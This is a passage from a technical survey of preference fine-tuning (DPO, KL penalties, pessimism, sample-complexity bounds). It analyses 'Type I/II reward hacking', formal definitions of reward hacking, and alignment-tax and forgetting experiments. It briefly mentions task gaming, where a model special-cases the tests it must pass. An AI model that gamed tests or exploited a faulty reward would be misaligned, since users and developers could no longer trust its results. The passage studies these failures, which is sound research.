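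That infinity overstates the problem, because it would also arise if the data left out only a response that the optimal policy almost never gives. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, proves bounds that allow any set of actions to be missing and that loosen in proportion to how often the optimal policy uses those actions. Leaving out rare responses therefore does little harm, but leaving out the initial model's usual good answers can still do a lot.

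*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) settles the single-step case for data generated by the reference policy. The table compares this result with multi-step results. $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of actions, and $H$ is the number of steps (in Liu's setting, the effective number under discounting). The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

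| Result | Source of the data | Records needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ji and colleagues, one step | Reference policy | $\dfrac{SAC}{\varepsilon \max\{\varepsilon, \beta\}}$ |
| Hao and colleagues, without pessimism | Any policy with finite $C$ | $\dfrac{e^{H(H+1)/\beta} H^8 SAC}{\beta\varepsilon}$ |
| Hao and colleagues, with pessimism | Any policy with finite $C$ | $\dfrac{H^7 SAC}{\beta\varepsilon}$ |
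| Liu, for $\beta \ge 1.4H$ | Any fixed distribution with finite $C$ | $\dfrac{H^3 SAC}{\beta\varepsilon}$ |
| Liu, for $\beta \ge 1.4H$ | Reference policy, no assumption about $C$ | $H\left(\dfrac{H^3 SA}{\beta\varepsilon}\right)^{1 + 6H/\beta}$ |

Ji and colleagues prove that no method can improve on their rate in the worst case. Liu proves the same for the fixed distribution when $C$ is at least 4 and $\varepsilon$ is small.

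The number of records $N$ needed to bring the shortfall down to $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ without a penalty, but only as $1/\varepsilon$ with one, once $\varepsilon$ is below $\beta$. The growth is slower because the shortfall with a penalty equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the final policy to the regularized optimum. When the errors in the estimated reward are small, this divergence depends on their squares, which shrink in proportion to $1/N$. For $\beta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the penalty reduces the number of records by a factor of ten. Part of this saving arises because a stronger penalty moves the optimum closer to the initial model, which makes it easier to reach. Hao and colleagues note that with a strong enough penalty, the reference policy may already be within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum without any data.

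### Whether pessimism is still needed

Hao and colleagues obtain the $1/\varepsilon$ rate without pessimism, but with an added exponential factor. With five steps and $\beta = 1$, that factor is $e^{30}$, or about $10^{13}$. These are upper bounds, so they don't show that a method without pessimism needs that much data.

Liu gives an example with a single decision where such a method fails even though the reference policy generated the data. Half of the time, the reference policy chooses a main action that succeeds with probability 3/4. Otherwise it picks at random among so many rare actions that most never appear in the data and few appear more than once. Each rare action succeeds with probability 1/2. About 15% of the rare actions appear exactly once and succeed, so their estimated success rate is 100%. When $\beta$ is small (at most 1/35 of the largest possible reward), a method that treats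 these estimates as accurate gives those actions at least half of the probability and loses at least 9% of the largest possible reward on average. Liu's pessimistic method avoids this.

This resembles the stray comparison in Rashidinejad and Tian's example of Type I reward hacking, but with no initial-data shift. Pessimism can therefore still be needed when the data is sampled from the initial model. At the other extreme, in Liu's simulation with a strong penalty ($\beta = 8H$), the method without pessimism lost less than both pessimistic versions.

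Pessimism can still damage a good initial model even with a KL penalty. In the two-action example with B succeeding 90% of the time, suppose the learner subtracts the same margins as before and uses $\beta = 0.1$. With typical averages in the data, the probability of B falls from 90% to 73% and the expected reward falls from 0.87 to 0.82. With 100 times as many records in the same proportions, the margins shrink and the expected reward rises to 0.90 instead. In this example, the method helps only if the dataset is large enough to make up for its poor coverage of B.

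### Several steps and random outcomes

The table's results for several steps matter less for single responses, because the chosen tokens fully determine the text. Liu shows that with such deterministic transitions, a fixed number of steps $H$ and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, no complete path is more than $e^{H/\beta}$ times as likely under the optimum as under the reference policy. This is the single-step bound with $H$ as the largest total reward.

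Random outcomes, such as a user's replies in a long conversation, remove this limit. The ratio can then grow without bound as the number of states increases. Liu proves a weaker form of coverage that survives. If an event has probability $p$ under the optimum, then under the reference policy its probability is at least

$$e^{-2.75 H/\beta}\; p^{\,1 + 6H/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 6H$, for instance, an event that occurs 1% of the time under the optimum occurs at least 0.006% of the time under the reference policy. This is why the last bound in the table needs no coverage assumption. Liu also proves that some worsening of this kind is unavoidable when $\beta \ge H$.

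All these results assume numerical rewards and separate estimates for each state and action, so they don't apply directly to language models trained on comparisons. Liu's sharpest rates also require a penalty so strong that the optimum never makes an action more than about twice as likely as the reference policy does. Even then, the constants are so large that, at the dataset sizes in Liu's simulations, the guaranteed limit on the loss was higher than the loss from returning the reference policy unchanged.

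## When fine-tuning damages what the initial model did well

With enough data, a KL penalty limits how much worse the final model can be than the initial one. This guarantee helps little when the data barely cover the initial model's best answers. Rashidinejad and Tian illustrate this situation, which they call Type II reward hacking, with an example that has three options and one misleading label.

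### One comparison against the best option

Option 3 has a true reward of 1, and options 1 and 2 have a true reward of 0. As in the Type I example, the model gives each option a probability proportional to $e^{\theta}$, with each $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The initial model has $\theta = (0, 0, 1)$, so it chooses option 3 about 58% of the time and each of the others about 21%. Its expected true reward is about 0.58, the highest possible for a policy of this form.

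Almost all of the $N$ comparisons pit option 1 against option 2. Each has a $1/N$ chance of pitting option 1 against option 3 instead. With a probability of at least $1/(e(1+e))$, or about 10%, option 3 appears exactly once and the judge wrongly prefers option 1. The oracle again supplies the best values of $\theta$ for options 1 and 2, which are both 0, so only $\theta(3)$ remains to be learned. The DPO loss on the stray comparison is

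$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[1 - \theta(3)]\big)$$

For any $\beta$, this loss falls as $\theta(3)$ falls, so DPO lowers $\theta(3)$ from 1 to 0. The final model gives each option a third of the time. Its expected true reward is 0.33, 42% less than the initial model's.

The final model is still close to the initial one:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac{1}{3}\log\frac{0.333}{0.576} + \tfrac{2}{3}\log\frac{0.333}{0.212} \approx 0.12 \text{ nats}$$

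(A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural.) For comparison, sampling two responses and keeping the better one can move a model by up to 0.19 nats. Yet the damage is almost as large as a divergence of 0.12 allows. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives

$$\big|J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})} \approx 0.244$$

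and the actual loss is 0.243. A developer who wanted to use this inequality to limit the loss to 0.01 would have to keep the divergence below 0.0002, which would leave almost no room to learn anything.

The damage depends on the shift between the initial model and the preference data. If $N = 1{,}000$ and the initial model had written both responses in every pair, about 490 of the pairs would have compared option 3 with a different option. The chance that most of those labels would have marked option 3 as the worse response is less than one in $10^{25}$.

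### Why the other methods fail too

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that four other methods also lose more than 0.1 of true reward in this example. The table gives each method's loss on the stray comparison and the parameter range for which the proof holds, with $\theta(3)$ written as $\theta$.

| Method | Loss on the stray comparison | Range | Final true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta(1-\theta))$ | Any $\beta > 0$ | 0.33 |
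| DPO with a supervised term | $-\log\sigma(\beta(1-\theta)) + \eta\log(2+e^{\theta})$ | Any $\beta > 0$, $\eta \ge 0$ | 0.33 |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(-\beta\theta - \gamma)$ | Any $\beta > 0$ and $\gamma$ | 0.33 |
| IPO | $\big(1 - \theta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\big)^2$ | $0 < \tau \le 1$ | 0.33 to 0.45 |
| χPO | $-\log\sigma(\mathrm{clip}[\beta\, g(\theta)])$ | $0 < \beta \le 1$ | 0.33 |

SimPO has no reference model, so nothing in its loss favors the initial value of $\theta(3)$. Researchers often add the supervised term to DPO to make training more stable. The term raises the probability of the chosen responses, which here are always option 1 or option 2, so it pushes the model further from option 3.

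IPO can limit the damage because it targets a fixed gap of $1/(2\tau)$ rather than an ever larger one. It reaches the uniform policy only when $\tau$ is at most ½. At $\tau = 1$ it stops halfway to that policy, with a true reward of 0.45, and at $\tau = 5$ the reward would be 0.55. A large $\tau$ would slow learning from correct labels just as much.

χPO adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, which gives

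$$g(\theta) = (1 - \theta) + \frac{(2+e)(1 - e^{\theta - 1})}{2 + e^{\theta}}$$

This grows from 0 to 1.99 as $\theta$ falls from 1 to 0. χPO also clips its reward gap at twice the largest possible reward, so at 2 here. When $\beta \le 1$, the gap never reaches the clip, and the loss keeps falling until the policy is uniform. With $\beta = 2$, gradient training would reach the clip about halfway and stop at a true reward of about 0.45. So the clip eventually stops the decline, which the chi-squared term doesn't do by itself, even though Huang and colleagues introduced that term specifically to prevent overoptimization. Their guarantee requires data from the initial model.

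The KL penalty is equally weak in the classical pipeline. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) analyzed nearly the same design, with 1,000 comparisons of one pair of options and a single comparison of another. As in the Type I example, the single comparison implies an infinite reward gap, which no finite penalty can offset. The limits on $\theta$ in the Type II example therefore make the damage look milder than it could be. Without them, option 3 would disappear and the true reward would go to 0. The oracle also reduces the damage. With the limits but no oracle, DPO would also raise $\theta$ for option 1 or 2, and the true reward would end between 0.16 and 0.21.

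### A worst case by construction

The initial model in this example is optimal, so fine-tuning can only leave it unchanged or make it worse. Real initial models have plenty of room to improve, and a fair assessment would weigh losses on some prompts against gains on others. The poorly covered option also becomes rarer as the dataset grows, as in the Type I example.

Most datasets do not cause this damage. Including datasets with several comparisons of option 3, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ damages the model in about 12% of cases when $N$ is large, and the average loss over all datasets is about 0.03. This is still a concern because a language model answers many prompts. Across 1,000 unrelated prompts of this kind, training would make the model worse on about 120 and better on none. If the prompts were similar, evidence from one could help with others and reduce that number, but a mistake on one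 could also spread to others.

The most important limit is that a learner can't tell from the data which label is wrong. In a second possible world, options 1 and 2 have a true reward of 1 and option 3 has a true reward of 0. Without the oracle, a learner could see the same data in both worlds, with a near tie between options 1 and 2 and one loss for option 3.

| | Option 3 is best | Option 3 is worst |
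| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that option 3 loses the comparison | 27% | 73% |
| True reward of the initial model | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| True reward of the uniform policy | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Moving to the uniform policy loses 0.24 if the initial model was right about option 3 and gains 0.24 if it was wrong. A learner with no other information should follow the label, because the label is more likely to be right than wrong. Keeping the initial model is better only if the learner was more than 73% confident, before seeing the label, that the initial model was right about option 3. If three comparisons had all gone against option 3, that prior confidence would have to be more than 95%.

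Whether DPO's response to the stray comparison is a mistake depends on how reliable the initial model is. Rashidinejad and Tian assume an optimal initial model, so in their setting it is a mistake. For a real model, the developer would need to know how reliable it is on the kinds of prompts where data are scarce. A high average benchmark score gives only a rough idea of that. A model might be excellent at arithmetic but often invent references, and the preference data could cover both poorly.

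### Protection against one type can cause the other

A similar limit applies to offline learning in general. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that picks one of several options using a fixed set of noisy reward records. If the option with the fewest records has $n$ of them, every algorithm has a worst-case loss of at least some constant divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Pessimistic algorithms, optimistic ones and ones that pick the highest average all come close to this limit. But they behave very differently on particular problems, and any algorithm that does as well as possible on one problem does arbitrarily worse than the best alternative on some other problem.

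A pessimistic algorithm does badly when all the well-covered options are bad. According to Xiao and colleagues, an optimistic algorithm would then pick one of the good options that were rarely tried, but they consider pessimism safer when nothing is known about which options the data cover. When five of ten options are chosen at random to be well covered, their bound for the pessimistic algorithm is better than their bound for the optimistic one in more than 99% of cases.

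The Type II example falls in the small remainder because the two well-covered options are the two bad ones. Coverage in preference data is far from random, so this can happen without bad luck. A developer who fine-tunes a strong model on responses from older or weaker models may well have many mediocre answers and few of the best ones. Damage doesn't necessarily follow, since DPO on weaker models' responses slightly improved a stronger model in Geng and colleagues' experiments.

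The Type I and Type II examples are similar enough to compare the same rules on both. In Instance 1 of the Type I example, option 1 is good, and option 3 is a bad one that the initial model gives too often. The table shows the expected true reward when the label on option 3 is wrong.

| Rule for option 3 | Type I example, Instance 1 | Type II example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the label, as DPO does | 0.42 | 0.33 |
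| Ignore the label and keep the initial $\theta(3)$ | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Assume the worst and set $\theta(3)$ to 0 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

Assuming the worst fixes the Type I example completely but does the full damage in the Type II example. Keeping the initial value preserves the good option in the Type II example, but also the bad option in the Type I example. A rule that reached 0.58 in both examples would need information about whether the initial model was right, and one comparison can't provide it.

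The same tension affects Rashidinejad and Tian's own work. They designed POWER as a remedy for Type I reward hacking. Their full method adds a separate mechanism against Type II, which keeps the final model closer to the initial one where data are scarce. They treat the balance between the two types as a setting for the developer to adjust, which is reasonable as long as the setting reflects what the developer knows about the initial model. A validation set can guide the choice only if it includes enough of the rare responses that the choice affects.

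### Whether this is reward hacking

"Reward hacking" usually means that a system finds a way to score highly without doing what its designers wanted. In the Type II example, the model had a good answer, one label went against it, and training made that answer less common. The model didn't find a way to score highly without doing what was wanted, so whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the definition.

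The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a true reward and a proxy reward *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The definition does not specify how a learner gets from one policy to the other or why the proxy is wrong.

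The Type II example meets this definition. Apart from a constant and the factor $\beta$, the implicit reward that DPO learns is 0 for options 1 and 2 and −1 for option 3. During training its expected value rises from −0.58 to −0.33 while the expected true reward falls from 0.58 to 0.33. But almost any imperfect reward meets the definition too, so calling a learned reward hackable is a very weak criticism. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the learner can choose any probabilistic policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

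Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition that separates reasonable proxies from hopeless ones. They start from a base policy, which in preference fine-tuning would be the initial model, and set two conditions:

1. The proxy has a positive correlation with the true reward over the base policy's own behavior.
2. A policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy.

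*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition. A proxy can be wrong about many policies and still be acceptable under this definition, as long as the policy optimized for it does no worse than the base policy.

The drop from 0.58 to 0.33 satisfies the condition on true reward. The condition on correlation fails because the learned reward exactly reverses the true one, giving a correlation of −1, the lowest possible. Laidlaw and colleagues use a reversed reward to explain why the correlation condition is needed. Optimizing the negative of the true reward would lower the true reward, but they argue that this is not reward hacking because nobody would regard such a reward as a proxy.

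On this definition, then, the Type II example is not a case of reward hacking. However, the exclusion comes from the example's small size rather than from anything essential to Type II. With only one option that differs from the rest, getting that option wrong means getting everything wrong. A learned reward for real responses would be right about many of them. Take an invented case with three responses:

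| Response | Initial probability | True reward | Learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The only error is that the learned reward undervalues A, the best response. Under the initial model, the learned and true rewards have a correlation of about 0.75. A policy that maximizes the learned reward always gives B, so the true reward falls from 0.70 to 0.50. Both of Laidlaw and colleagues' conditions hold. (With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the true reward would rise to 0.76 instead, because the model would mostly give up C and keep much of A.)

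*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a more familiar example. A model produces two ordinary outputs 49% of the time each and a third output 2% of the time. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 because it wrongly favors a feature of the rare output. The reward looks informative on samples from the model, where its correlation with true acceptability is about 0.88, but full optimization selects the rare output.

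| Case | Change in true reward | Correlation under the initial model | Proxy rises as true reward falls | Meets both of Laidlaw and colleagues' conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare output overvalued | 0.74 → 0.40 | 0.88 | Yes | Yes |
| Type I example, Instance 1 | 0.33 → 0.42 | 0.50 | No | No |
| Type II example | 0.58 → 0.33 | −1 | Yes | No |
| Response A undervalued | 0.70 → 0.50 | 0.75 | Yes | Yes |

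Instance 1 of the Type I example fits the term "reward hacking" least well, since DPO improves the model there. Laidlaw and colleagues explicitly exclude results that are mediocre but no worse than the base policy. Rashidinejad and Tian include them because they measure the shortfall from the best attainable policy. Under their broader definition, any large statistical error in a learned reward can count as reward hacking, even if the model did not get worse.

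### The objection that nothing is exploited

Other definitions put more weight on how the proxy fails. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sorts reward hacking into four levels of exploitation, from padding answers with features that raise the score to tampering with the tests. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) says reward hacking occurs when there is a state-action pair whose proxy reward is far higher than its true reward. Taken literally, this definition excludes cases where the proxy only undervalues something good.

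For a reward learned from comparisons, though, the difference between overvaluing and undervaluing depends partly on where we put the zero, because comparisons determine only differences in reward. If we add 1 to every score in the Type II example, the learned reward becomes 1 for the two bad options and 0 for the good one. The bad options are now overvalued, but the policy that maximizes the reward is the same. We can call option 3 undervalued only if we take the well-covered options as the standard. This is sensible, since the data support their scores much better, but it means that the distinction is about which response has the unreliable score.

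Undervaluation also appears in the work that formally defined hackability. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. The proxy rewards only the attic, so cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would get twice as much value from the latter. This happens even though the proxy doesn't overvalue any room.

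So the sign of the error is not a good reason to reject the name. A better reason is that in ordinary reward hacking, optimization searches out the responses with the largest overestimates, but it does not search for undervalued responses in the same way. If the initial model had divided its 58% equally among ten equally good answers and one stray label had gone against one of them, the same drop in $\theta$ would have caused a loss of 0.016 instead of 0.243, because the other nine would have taken over most of the lost probability. The danger is greatest where the model has one good way to answer and no close substitute.

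The model in the Type II example also moves in a different direction than it would in reward hacking. Liu and colleagues describe reward hacking as a drift toward responses with a high predicted reward but a lower true reward, and connect it with a policy that leaves the reward model's training distribution. In the Type II example, training brings the model closer to the data. With $N = 1{,}000$, the KL divergence of the model from the data falls from about 3.7 nats to 1.9, and the two options that gain probability are the ones that the data cover best. A developer who monitored the final-data shift for signs of reward hacking would see that shift shrink while the model got worse.

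### What the name adds and what it hides

The reply to the objection is that fine-tuning still maximizes the learned reward at the expense of the true one. Calling this reward hacking distinguishes losses caused by errors in the learned reward from those caused by, say, a learning rate that is too high. It also leads to testable predictions. The losses should be concentrated on good responses that the data rarely cover, and they should be worse where the labels happened to go against those responses. Adding a few accurate comparisons of those responses should prevent the losses.

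The name "reward hacking" may suggest the wrong remedy. It will probably lead people to think of making the learner more cautious about unfamiliar responses. Pessimism does this, and in the Type II example it eliminates the good option even when the label is correct. Zhu and colleagues use *reward overfitting* for the error in the fitted reward and *overoptimization* for what happens when a policy maximizes that reward. For Type II, "reward overfitting" describes the cause more accurately than "reward hacking", although it leaves out the loss of something the model could already do.

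The term "reward hacking" also has other uses that don't fit here. A LessWrong post titled *confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploiting a faulty training reward from *task gaming*, in which a model cheats on a task a user has given it, for example by special-casing the tests it must pass. Type II involves no such cheating. The post adds that we could attribute an implicit reward to any training process, even pretraining, and then describe every unwanted result as an exploited reward, but that this would be unhelpfully broad. An implicit reward is easier to justify for DPO than for most training methods, since DPO's loss function is derived from a reward-maximization problem. The warning is still relevant to damage that has little to do with the reward.

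The supervised term in DPO is an example. Suppose that $N = 1{,}000$, $\beta = 0.1$ and the single comparison of option 3 has the *correct* label. Plain DPO then leaves the initial model alone. But 999 of the 1,000 chosen responses are still option 1 or option 2, and the supervised term makes the model imitate them. Any weight above about 0.0002 on that term brings the model down to the uniform policy, with the same loss of 0.24 as before. Every comparison of unequal options now has the right label, so the loss comes from imitating worse responses rather than from mislabeling a good one.

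A developer could test for the cause by correcting the labels and training again. If the ability survives, errors in the learned reward probably caused the damage. If it disappears anyway, as it would if the supervised term were the cause, calling the problem Type II reward hacking would lead the developer to look for labeling errors that don't exist. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, for instance, models became less likely to refuse unsafe requests even though the labels favored refusals over answers.

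## How much ability is lost, and why

Developers usually discover that a model has lost an ability when it scores lower on a benchmark that fine-tuning did not target. Researchers call this drop an *alignment tax*. Type II reward hacking would cause such a drop, but so would several other problems, and better labels would solve only some of them.

OpenAI described the alignment tax in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with demonstrations, a reward model and PPO. Labelers much preferred its answers to GPT-3's, but it did worse on tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), sentence completion (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. OpenAI then mixed the PPO updates with updates that raised the likelihood of ordinary pretraining text. This reduced all the losses and took HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, though the model still trailed on the other tests. A stronger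 KL penalty worked less well, because it lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored the SQuAD and DROP scores. A likely reason is that PPO computes the penalty on the fine-tuning prompts, so it does little to limit how much the model changes on other kinds of prompt.

### Four possible causes

| Cause | Where losses should appear | What should reverse them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance errors in labels (Type II) | Good responses that the data rarely cover, where the few labels went against them | More independent labels on the same pairs |
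| A reward that doesn't value the skill | Prompts where judges overlook the skill | Judges who check for it |
| Forgetting | Tasks absent from the data, even with a perfect reward | Practice on the old tasks, or a smaller change to the model |
| Changed length or format | Tests with strict rules about form | More tolerant scoring, or examples in the prompt |

A reward that gives no credit for a skill is misspecified, and Liu and colleagues treat reward hacking in general as a result of misspecification. Judges who overlook faulty arithmetic will keep overlooking it, so collecting more labels from them won't fix the reward. Forgetting can happen even when the reward is correct, because a network uses the same parameters for many tasks and an update that helps with one can disturb another.

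The causes can also overlap. For example, a model might forget the format a test requires, or learn a new one because the judges preferred it.

### A coding score that fell to almost zero

Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) report one of the most severe losses in *The Perfect Blend* and attribute it to reward hacking. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with supervised learning and a short run of DPO, then with 600 PPO updates against a single reward model. The prompts covered chat, instructions, mathematics, coding and safety. The table shows the percentage of programming problems solved, with and without four worked examples in the prompt.

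| Test | Supervised model | After short DPO | After PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval, no examples | 9 | 15 | 0.6 |
| HumanEval, four examples | 62 | 70 | 66 |
| MBPP, no examples | 50 | 51 | 0.2 |
| MBPP, four examples | 55 | 57 | 62 |

After PPO, the model still solved 62% of the MBPP problems when it was shown four examples, so it hadn't lost the ability to program. PPO probably taught it to present its code in a form that the tests couldn't process, and the examples showed it the right form again. Even before PPO, the supervised model's HumanEval score depended heavily on the examples. A change of format can still matter a great deal to a user who runs the code automatically.

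To remedy this, Xu and colleagues added judges, some fixed rules and others language models, that checked each response for particular failures. Training then favored responses that passed every check and had a high reward. The best version solved 76% of the HumanEval problems and 63% of the MBPP problems without examples. When they removed all the judges, both scores dropped again after about 180 updates. The reward model had evidently failed to penalize whatever made the code unusable, so a flaw in the reward and a change of format probably acted together. Chance errors are an unlikely explanation, since they would have affected only some of the problems.

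### What ordinary DPO costs

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, measured how much ability models lose in standard DPO training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Anthropic's human-labeled dialogues, using either about 44,000 pairs judged for helpfulness or 43,000 judged for harmlessness. Five benchmarks covered general knowledge (MMLU), science questions (ARC-Challenge), instruction-following (IFEval), programming (HumanEval) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The table gives the change in each score, in percentage points, after three passes through the data.

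| Model and labels | MMLU | ARC | IFEval | HumanEval | GSM8K | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, helpfulness | −2.6 | −2.1 | −9.9 | −3.7 | −8.6 | −5.4 |
| Llama, harmlessness | −3.1 | −3.8 | −6.4 | −5.5 | −8.3 | −5.4 |
| Qwen, helpfulness | −0.5 | 0.0 | −6.0 | −4.9 | −0.2 | −2.3 |
| Qwen, harmlessness | −0.5 | −0.8 | −2.8 | 0.0 | −3.3 | −1.5 |

MMLU and ARC are multiple-choice tests, which Kim and colleagues scored by comparing the probabilities of the options. In the other three tests, the model has to write an answer. The average loss is larger on the written tests in every row, and for Llama trained on helpfulness it is 7.4 points against 2.3. Changes in length or format would produce this pattern, because they can't affect a test in which the model writes nothing. A slight loss of skill could also produce it, because a written solution has many steps and the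 model can go wrong at any of them. Individual figures are also noisy, since HumanEval, for example, has only 164 problems, and a loss of 3.7 points means six fewer solved.

Training on a random 5% of the pairs did less damage in all four cases, with average losses of 0.7 to 2.1 points. This doesn't rule out chance errors as a cause, even though they should average out as comparisons accumulate. The full run made about 1,030 updates and the small one only about 50, so the model had far more opportunity to drift in the full run. More pairs also bring in more responses that appear only once, so chance errors need not average out.

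A better-controlled experiment divided the dialogues into five equal parts and trained a separate Llama model on each, which keeps the number of updates the same. Kim and colleagues sorted the pairs in three ways:

- **By the initial model's preference.** They took the difference between the average log-probability per token of the chosen and rejected responses. The part with the smallest differences cost 0.08 points and the part with the largest cost 3.48.
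- **By length.** Pairs of similar length cost 0.38 points and pairs of very different length cost 2.19.
- **By shared vocabulary with the benchmarks' subject matter.** The losses ranged from 0.73 to 1.43 points with no clear trend.

The first result doesn't fit Type II well. Type II damage should come from labels that go against responses the initial model favors. But Kim and colleagues found that pairs were riskier when the label agreed with the initial model, and they gave those pairs three times the weight when sorting. They argue that such pairs teach the model little and only exaggerate what it already prefers. The squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland describe could also explain the result, because a large difference in favor of the chosen response often means that the rejected one was very unlikely.

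The length result also has two plausible explanations. Kim and colleagues suggest that pairs of unequal length produce larger gradients. Alternatively, the model could have learned to write longer or shorter answers, which would hurt its score on IFEval, where some instructions specify a length. If the model forgot tasks because they were absent from the preference data, the loss should have been smallest for the pairs whose vocabulary was most like the benchmarks', but it wasn't. This is weak evidence against that explanation, since shared words are a crude measure of shared skills and all five parts of the dialogue data probably contain little mathematics or code.

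Kim and colleagues then combined the three measures to choose the safest 5% of the pairs. The average losses shrank to between 0.1 and 0.9 points, and the models learned to rank held-out pairs at least as well as when trained on the full data. Much of the loss was therefore avoidable without new labels or a new training objective. Ranking accuracy is a limited measure of success, though, because models that rank pairs well don't always give better answers, as Rafailov and colleagues found with summaries.

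### One task collapses and another survives

An average over benchmarks can hide large differences between tasks. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) examined three narrow tasks about company filings, using eight training runs and fixing the analysis plan before six of them. The model was Qwen3.5-4B, and training changed only added parameters, equal to 0.034% of the total. The objective was a length-normalized form of DPO plus a supervised term on the chosen responses.

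In 378 of the 549 training pairs, the chosen response was a long analysis and the rejected one was a shortened version without the figures and dates. In the other 171, the rejected response called the wrong software tool but was otherwise identical. Each test had 160 items.

| Task | Required output | Training pairs for this task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
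| Extraction | A record with three fields | 0 | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Tool call | A tool name and its arguments | 171 | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Routing | One of five labels | 0 | 93.8% | 63.6% |

Extraction and routing were both absent from the preference data, but only routing collapsed, so absence alone can't explain the loss. Extraction may have benefited from familiar material, since at least half of its items used a company and filing section that also appeared together in the training pairs. Yuan suggests that format matters too, because routing requires a bare label while most of the training pairs favored long prose. Three tasks are too few to tell these explanations apart.

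Invalid labels explain only part of the decline in routing accuracy. At the end of training, 10.6% of answers were not valid labels, and another 25.8% were valid but wrong. At the start, the two kinds of error together made up 6.2% of answers, so valid but wrong answers account for at least about two-thirds of the decline. Invalid labels were more common midway through training, at 19.6%, when the model invented labels that resembled the real ones. They then became less common, but valid but wrong answers kept increasing.

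On extraction, a strict scorer can make a change in answer format look like a large loss of ability. Midway through training, average accuracy was 61.6% with exact matching, but 98.8% when the scorer also accepted "Item 1" in place of "1".

Random errors in the preference labels are a poor explanation for the routing loss. The rejected responses were deliberately damaged versions of good ones, so few labels could have been wrong, and no comparison involved routing. DPO's implicit reward measures only changes in probability, so it comes to undervalue the right answer whenever a wrong one overtakes it during training. Calling the routing loss Type II on that basis would not distinguish it from any other such case. The supervised term may also have contributed, but Yuan leaves a run without it to future work.

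### Forgetting without a learned reward

The clearest evidence that forgetting is a separate cause comes from experiments in which the reward depends only on whether an answer is right, so errors in a reward learned from preferences can't explain the lost ability.

In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time and measured the average loss of performance on other tasks, including mathematics and safety. The target tasks were instruction-following, general knowledge and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. One group of models learned to imitate correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Another was trained with GRPO, which samples several answers from the current model and reinforces the correct ones. Figures in the table are in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

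| Model and target task | Imitation: gain | Imitation: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

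Chen and colleagues attribute GRPO's advantage to on-policy data rather than to its KL penalty. When they removed the penalty, the balance between gains and losses stayed about the same, except in instruction-tuned Llama models.

Collecting the model's own answers once, before training, did not prevent forgetting. When the 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on its own correct answers to the knowledge questions, it lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when it trained on the larger model's answers and 0.3 with GRPO. The only initial-data shift in its own answers came from removing the wrong ones. In tests with two Qwen models, collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented the forgetting. So the data have to match the model as it changes during training, as well as at the start.

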